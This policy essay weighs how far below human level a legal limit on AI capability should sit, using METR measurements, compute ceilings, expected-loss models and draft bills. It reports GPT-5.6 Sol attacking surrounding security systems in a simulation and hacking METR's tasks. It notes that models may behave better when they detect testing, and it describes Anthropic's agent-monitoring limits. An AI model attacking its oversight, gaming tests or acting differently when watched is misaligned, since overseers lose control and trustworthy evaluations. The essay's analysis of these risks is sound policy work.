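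In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The evidence has since become more worrying. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying confidential data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express.

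The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives the team's tentative estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, enough on its own to raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

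These figures depend heavily on how analysts treat the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than ordinary research. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions.

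Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of pace as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

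It is doubtful that the condition of compounding acceleration is met. AI can double the pace of research while staff and computing power are also growing, yet be unable to sustain the acceleration alone. METR's result is therefore compatible with feedback still below the threshold set out by Cunningham and colleagues, though their 9 per cent figure may already be out of date.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff were exaggerating, which is easy in an informal poll, or something other than their own work limits progress. METR's team saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But CNA reports that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions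 to the most important stages of training without people.

If the danger begins when AI takes over AI research, a human-level line would be close to the right place. It would still unnecessarily prohibit a system that matched people at most work but couldn't improve an algorithm. Permitting a dangerous system is probably the more serious error. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A system could advance rapidly in the first without advancing much in the second, so a line based on broad performance would permit a system that was driving AI progress while remaining below human level in most kinds of work.

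### Copies, speed and access

Being better than people is not enough to make a system dangerous. Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s and have harmed nobody. Even a system with human-level ability at everything might be fairly harmless if there were only one copy, because it would be like adding one competent person to a world that already has billions, some of them malicious. On this view, a single system would have to be far above human level before it could cause a catastrophe, so a line drawn at human level would also prohibit systems that pose little danger.

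However, software usually runs as more than one copy. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose an agent had a one-in-a-million chance per day of breaking into an outside system. A company with one such agent could expect a break-in about every 2,700 years, while a company with 30,000 could expect about 11 a year, even though each agent would have the same ability.

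Anthropic checks its agents' actions with an automatic monitor, which examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Many of these may have been false alarms. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automatic review, and only about 50 of the most serious cases went to a person. So the number of copies also limits how closely people can supervise them.

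Software with speed and access can do a great deal of damage without general intelligence. In 2017 a computer worm called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world and caused damage commonly estimated at about $10 billion. It could not have passed any test of human-level performance. The people who wrote it supplied the intelligence, and the worm only had to copy itself quickly and reach the right machines.

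For this reason, Jackson and colleagues assess the risk of an AI system as a whole, including its tools, its interfaces and the software around the model. Their method examines what a system can do, what it can act on, and how the two combine. A developer could take a model that is safe as a chatbot and make it dangerous by giving it a company's passwords, without changing the model.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in fits this view. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the test conditions mattered as well as the agents' ability. It then built a simulation with very hard hacking tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra, which is considerably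 better at hacking, never did.

In that simulation at least, the more capable model was safer. This is weak evidence about Astra's behaviour elsewhere, because OpenAI was testing its own product in a setting modelled on an incident it already knew about. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. But the result shows that willingness to break rules does not always rise with ability.

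If danger depends on copies and access, a human-level line would forbid some low-risk systems, such as a single capable system on an isolated computer, and permit some dangerous ones, such as thousands of ordinary systems with access to a power grid. Moving the line could reduce one error only by increasing the other. Aguirre's requirement of high autonomy would deal with part of the problem, but it does not limit the number of copies.

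### Tests that could separate the possibilities

Researchers could learn more by varying a system's general ability separately from its surroundings. They could have it attempt a major attack on a closed copy of a real network, and measure how much it speeds up AI research when staff numbers and computing power stay fixed. A successful attack or research gains above the self-sustaining threshold would count as dangerous. The table lists the results to expect under each possibility.

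| System under test | Danger comes early | Danger depends on copies and access | Danger begins near human level | Danger begins far above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below human level, a few copies with ordinary tools | Dangerous | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Below human level, thousands of copies with wide access | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe | Safe |
| Human level, thousands of copies with wide access | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe |

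Researchers should start with the first row, which is the least risky, and stop at the first dangerous result. Nobody could safely confirm that danger begins far above human level, because that would mean building a system well past the proposed line. Three safe results would support the idea, but they might also mean that the researchers failed to think of the right attack.

The gap between human level and serious danger may also differ between fields. Astra's results suggest that in computer security the danger may come before human level, whereas the biology trial found little sign of this with 2025 models. A larger trial with current models would be especially useful. If many more novices succeeded with help from a system that was still worse than most people at ordinary work, this would be strong evidence that a human-level line misses dangerous systems in biology too.

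For AI research, the most useful measurements would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see which limits their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how quickly their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could help other developers advance faster. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to withhold the figures governments would need to judge whether AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration.

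## How far below human level a prudent line would sit

Since nobody knows whether danger begins above or below human level, a cautious government might set its limit well below human level. Some campaigners have proposed limits that existing models already exceed, while critics think even a ban at human level would sacrifice too much. A sensible margin has to balance the chance of an early catastrophe against the benefits people would lose by stopping sooner, and give inspectors time to notice that a system is getting close.

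### Ceilings on computing power

MIRI has published the most detailed plan for a line well below human level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller projects would not need approval or monitoring.

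This ceiling is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10^24. Both date from 2025, and neither was that year's most capable model. Under the agreement, people could keep using them, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Once the model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which is more intrusive. MIRI's agreement is mainly meant to prevent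 superintelligence, but it is designed to halt progress earlier, before AI can match people at everything and automate AI research.

Ability can keep rising under a fixed ceiling on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations would be enough to match gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Even so, the ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

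The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone using a permitted cluster to break the rules would therefore be slow, at least until algorithms improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested a lower limit of eight advanced chips in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

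Other ceilings are much higher. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations, and Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations and running a system at 10^20 operations a second. His training cap is 1,000 times MIRI's, a gap equivalent to more than six years of algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The purposes differ, since Aguirre wants to preserve powerful tools and the bill's pause is temporary. But people with similar fears have chosen very different numbers, which supports the complaint that computing power has no natural point at which to set a limit.

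### What a low line would give up

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He expects more capable systems to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers AI's benefits already tangible and many of its worst risks speculative.

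The tangible benefits of AI come from models that already exist, and most proposals would let people keep using those. A ban would give up the benefits of future models, which are also speculative but could be very large. If better AI would have produced a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a halt that delayed the drug by ten years would lead to a million more deaths. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last for decades, and they admit that it would give up beneficial abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

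Castro also argued that China would not stop just because the United States did. That is an objection to a ban by one country rather than to a low line, and MIRI largely accepts it. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might take only around six months to catch up if the United States paused. But a low line could make an international agreement harder to keep, because a country gains more by secretly ignoring a limit that is further below current technology.

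### A model of the margin

In a simple model, the margin between human level, H, and the prohibition line, L, depends on the two kinds of loss. H and L are points on a scale of ability that starts at zero. B is the benefit people lose if AI stops at zero rather than at H, C is the loss from a catastrophe, and p is the chance that danger begins at or below H.

The model assumes that the chance of danger beginning at or below L is p(L/H)², so at half of human level it is a quarter of p. It also assumes that developers build right up to the line, as navies did with cruisers, and that a catastrophe follows if danger begins at or below that point. The expected loss is then

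C·p(L/H)² + B(1 − L/H)

Raising the line increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is lowest when

L/H = B/(2pC)

or at human level itself if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose the harm from a catastrophe would be ten times the benefit, so that C = 10B. If p is 0.05, the best line is at human level, with no margin. If p is 0.1, it is at half of human level, and if p is 0.3, it is at a sixth. A reader who gives more weight to Astra's hacking than to the biology trial will choose a higher p, and so a lower line.

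All these inputs are invented, and C = 10B is surely too low for a catastrophe that kills everyone. If C were 1,000B, a p of only 0.001 would put the best line at half of human level. Ball's estimate of 0.01 per cent would justify no margin unless C were more than 5,000B, even if all of that risk lay at or below human level. Since only the product of p and C matters, two governments could agree on the probability of disaster and still want very different lines because they chose different values for C.

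The squared curve is also an assumption. If risk is concentrated closer to human level, an exponent of 3 or 4 may fit better than 2. The table shows the best line for C = 10B, as a share of human level.

| p | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 33% | 44% |

With an exponent of 1, no partial margin is better than both extremes. Governments should set the line at human level if pC is less than B, and at zero if pC is greater. The case for stopping partway therefore depends on the risk rising faster than the benefit as AI approaches human level, which is plausible but which nobody has shown.

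If the curve is roughly right, small errors in placing the line add little to the expected loss. With p at 0.1 and C at 10B, the expected loss is 0.75B for the best line, 0.79B for a line at 30 or 70 per cent of human level, and B for a line at zero or at human level.

The main difficulty is that "half of human level" means different things on different scales. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025, so a line at half would have forbidden it. AI had been gaining about one point a month on that scale, so the upper half would represent about four years of progress. But if the scale is time horizon, and that doubles every four months, AI would go from half of human level to human level in only four months. A government that wants a working limit should therefore first decide how much warning it needs.

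### From a line to an operating trigger

An operating trigger is the measured value at which work must stop so that no system crosses the line. For this calculation, a time horizon of 160 hours can stand in for the line. An AI at that level would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person four 40-hour weeks. The choice is arbitrary, but METR has measured time horizons for models released over several years, which provides a trend to work from.

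METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It used five tasks and called the work preliminary. METR's confidential study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. Doing both in sequence would take about three months. If a regulator then needed two months to reach a decision and make the company obey, the total would be five months.

Two months would be quick, especially if the company went to court. A government may also lack the power to act. According to Mondaq (2026), the UK government rejected a proposal by members of the House of Lords for last-resort powers to order the shutdown of AI systems and data centres. If time horizons double every four months, a five-month process allows 1.25 doublings before work stops.

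Inspectors must also allow for measurement error. Under METR's usual rule on cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an upper bound of 40. The upper bound is about 3.5 times the central value, or 1.8 doublings. Allowing for both delay and error gives

trigger = 160 / (2^(5/4) × 40/11.3) ≈ 19 hours

Neither allowance covers improvements made after training. Users can give a finished model better tools, a better harness or extra training on a particular skill. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most improved test results by the same amount as a fivefold increase in training computation, and some by the same amount as a twentyfold one. The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Nobody has a reliable way to convert these gains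 into time horizons, so the table's one doubling is an illustration.

| Allowance added | Total doublings | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 160 hours |
| Five months for testing and enforcement | 1.25 | 67 hours |
| Measurement error | 3.07 | 19 hours |
| Improvements after training | 4.07 | 9.5 hours |

A model that anyone can download needs a larger safety margin below human level than one that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded model, and strangers may still be improving it years later.

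The faster AI progresses, the lower the trigger has to be. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace the trigger falls from 19 hours to about 14. Progress could also speed up during the five months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic might be improving its models 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If time horizons doubled every two months, the trigger would be about 8 hours.

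Slow enforcement has an even larger effect. If enforcement took a year instead of two months, the trigger would be between 3 and 4 hours at the four-month pace. But if the law made developers stop work while inspectors tested a system, the delay would no longer matter and the trigger would rise to about 45 hours. Developers who want a higher trigger could therefore offer to stop during testing.

### Systems already past the trigger

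In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". That is above the 14-hour trigger, and because it is a lower bound, the true value may be above 19 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the trigger is about 17 hours, so Astra, with a time horizon of about 40 hours, is well past it. On these assumptions, OpenAI should have stopped before it built Astra. Two more doublings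 would take the time horizon to 160 hours, around April 2027 if the trend continues from Astra's release.

This verdict depends on the allowance for measurement error. With no allowance, the trigger would be 61 hours and Astra would be below it. The trigger drops to 40 hours if inspectors allow for a true value about 1.5 times the measured one. The longer tasks should make measurement easier, but Faisal notes that METR mostly estimated how long people would take on them, so an error of 50 per cent seems quite possible.

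Testing only public models would also miss part of the danger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A prohibition triggered by a model's release could therefore come months too late.

There are good reasons to think that Astra is further from human level than its time horizon suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in ordinary research, because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. According to Faisal, Naam put the time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times as long.

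OpenAI's own figures also suggest a large gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The agents' 50 per cent time horizon on this work is therefore probably two or three hours, far below a week. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough for METR to use.

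If the 160-hour line refers to ordinary professional work, AI is still some way from even a 14-hour trigger. For hacking, though, METR's tasks may be a better guide to the danger than OpenAI's office tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. A cautious government would use the tests on which AI does best, but it should expect to stop AI well before AI can do a month's work in most jobs.

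### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Developers' early safety frameworks contained explicit margins. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (the number of training operations, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that training could continue during testing. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 required tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

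If each year developers use four times as many operations and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and a sixfold buffer lasts almost nine months. That would cover the five months in the trigger calculation and leave some room for error.

Later frameworks rely more on judgement. In 2025 Google DeepMind described "alert thresholds", test results indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests, but no longer gave a fixed multiple. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release when a model reaches the High level, and also during development when it reaches Critical. The gap between the two levels gives OpenAI some warning, but the framework does not specify how long it should be.

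These buffers are also of little use if a company carries on after a test gives warning, even nine months early. The sponsors' release of 3 September, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had weakened its pledge that February.

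A buffer can also begin too late. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, and for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. If a developer can't tell how close it is to a threshold, its buffer may be much smaller than it believes.

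### A public line with a trigger beneath it

Human level attracts support because everyone has heard of it, and "somewhat below human level" lacks that advantage. Negotiators who have moved from human level to 90 per cent of it have no obvious reason to refuse 85 or 95. They are in the position of Schelling's retreating army, which has no obvious place to stop once it has left the river.

One solution is for governments to announce human level as the line and put a lower trigger in a technical annex. Aviation works in a similar way. Everyone understands that an airliner mustn't run out of fuel, but the rules require its pilots to plan to land with enough for another 30 minutes. The rule protects passengers even if they don't know about it.

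The arrangement would be hard to defend when a system passed the trigger but was clearly below the public line. Many experts denied that Astra was AGI, so a government that stopped it at 17 hours would have to explain why it was banning a popular product that hadn't reached human level. The developer could truthfully say it had followed the rule as the public understood it.

Rival governments would also have to agree on the trigger. If they negotiated over every input, the country in the lead could argue for a longer doubling time and a smaller measurement error. They would do better to settle the method first and let a joint technical body update the inputs. Governments could also round the result to 16 hours, or two working days, because "no AI that can do two days of skilled work on its own" is easier to remember than 19 hours or 10^24 operations. That limit would still need agreed tasks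 and a success rate, but it would recover some of the clarity lost by moving below human level.

OpenAI has proposed a different technical measure. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published figures for how its models' perplexity had improved over time and suggested using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities q₁ to q_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

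exp(−(ln q₁ + … + ln q_N)/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At one in four, the perplexity is 4, which is better. Developers can track this number during training, and a model can't improve it by hacking a test, as Sol did with METR's tasks. But perplexity depends on the text and how the developer divides it into pieces, so governments would have to standardise both. Perplexity might be a useful early warning, but it doesn't measure gains from later training and better tools, or show whether a model can break into a power station.

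### A freeze at today's level

Governments could instead forbid any system more capable than the best one that exists on a chosen date. They would then not need to define human level or estimate where danger begins. The status quo is also a natural focal point once governments tie it to a date.

The economist Florian Diekert studied a similar choice in *Threatening thresholds?* (2017). In his model, several players share a resource that recovers fully after each period unless their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. If it does, they lose the resource for ever. They know only that their past level of use was safe, and trying a higher level reveals only whether they have crossed the threshold. Diekert found that players should take such a risk at most once. If their known safe level of use is valuable enough, they can settle on taking no risk, even though each acts in its own interest.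 If it is worth little, they use up the resource immediately.

The more today's AI is worth, the less risk players should accept to improve it. Suppose it is worth 100 a year and a better system would add 10, but with some chance of losing everything. The gamble is worthwhile only if that chance is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If today's AI were worth only 20, players would accept a chance of up to 10/30, or about 33 per cent. Castro's claim that AI already brings tangible benefits can therefore support a freeze, because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too.

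Diekert's result looks more hopeful than the experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. The results differ because the students in the experiments had to make sacrifices to get out of danger, whereas Diekert's players start out safe and only have to stay where they are. A freeze would put governments in the same position as Diekert's players, provided that today's level is safe.

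That condition is doubtful. In the model, players learn at once whether they have crossed the threshold, but an AI system might seem harmless for a year before someone found a dangerous use for it. Its users could also run more copies of it and give it more access without making it more capable. A freeze at Astra's level would also be only two doublings below a 160-hour line, and the trigger calculation requires about three.

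A freeze also requires someone to define today's level. The leading company would want to count its unreleased models, while its rivals would want to count only public ones or to catch up first. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids this argument by limiting training operations, but algorithms could keep improving within that limit. According to the Los Angeles Times, developers could deploy advanced systems with federal approval once the pause ended.

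### Clauses on modification and precursors

A statute can also widen its margin through its definitions. The ban described in the 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar covers a system that exhibits the forbidden abilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. This wording covers improvements made after training, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by leaving out a tool that a customer could easily add.

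How much the clause covers depends on the word "easily". Nvidia could easily add its harness to Claude Opus 5 once it had the idea, but Anthropic might not have foreseen it. A clearer clause could cover any modification that uses known methods and costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the limit would be $5 million. The clause would still miss methods invented after the model was trained, so a margin would still be needed, though it could be smaller.

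The American bill as introduced would prohibit systems much further below human level. Reason quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

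Reason argues that current AI already qualifies for the ban. The sponsors' release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, and the bill's list of traits includes automating research and hacking past restrictions. The argument is persuasive on hacking but less certain on research. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. The bill already forbids these agents if automating any part of the research process is enough, but not if a system has to automate the whole process. Unless the sponsors state which they mean, a court would have to choose between a ban on present-day AI and a ban on something that may not exist yet.

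The UK bill treats precursors in a more graduated way. The draft by ControlAI distinguishes three kinds:

- Resources, which include computing power. Large suppliers must keep a register of their customers and report to the government.
- Skills, which include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers must take prescribed precautions against improving them.
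- Accelerants, which include automated AI research. Pursuing one intentionally is a crime with the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence, life in prison.

Under the draft, an AI also counts as having a skill "independently" if a person's involvement is only "nominal or perfunctory", such as an employee clicking "approve" at every step.

This would nearly freeze progress in the four skills. A developer whose work produces a "material improvement" in one of them is presumed to have created a substantial risk of superintelligence, and could be guilty of recklessness if it hadn't properly considered that risk. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it "meaningful", a word that has already caused problems in developers' frameworks. Precautions must also cover other abilities that could improve a forbidden skill. An AI that gets better at finding software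 bugs will probably get better at exploiting them, so the clause could restrict progress in ordinary programming.

ControlAI's draft includes a way to adjust the margin. Before prescribing precautions, the minister must publish the threats they are meant to prevent, the evidence that they will work, and the reasons for thinking that they restrict no more than necessary. The minister must review that assessment at least every six months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they could more than triple between reviews.
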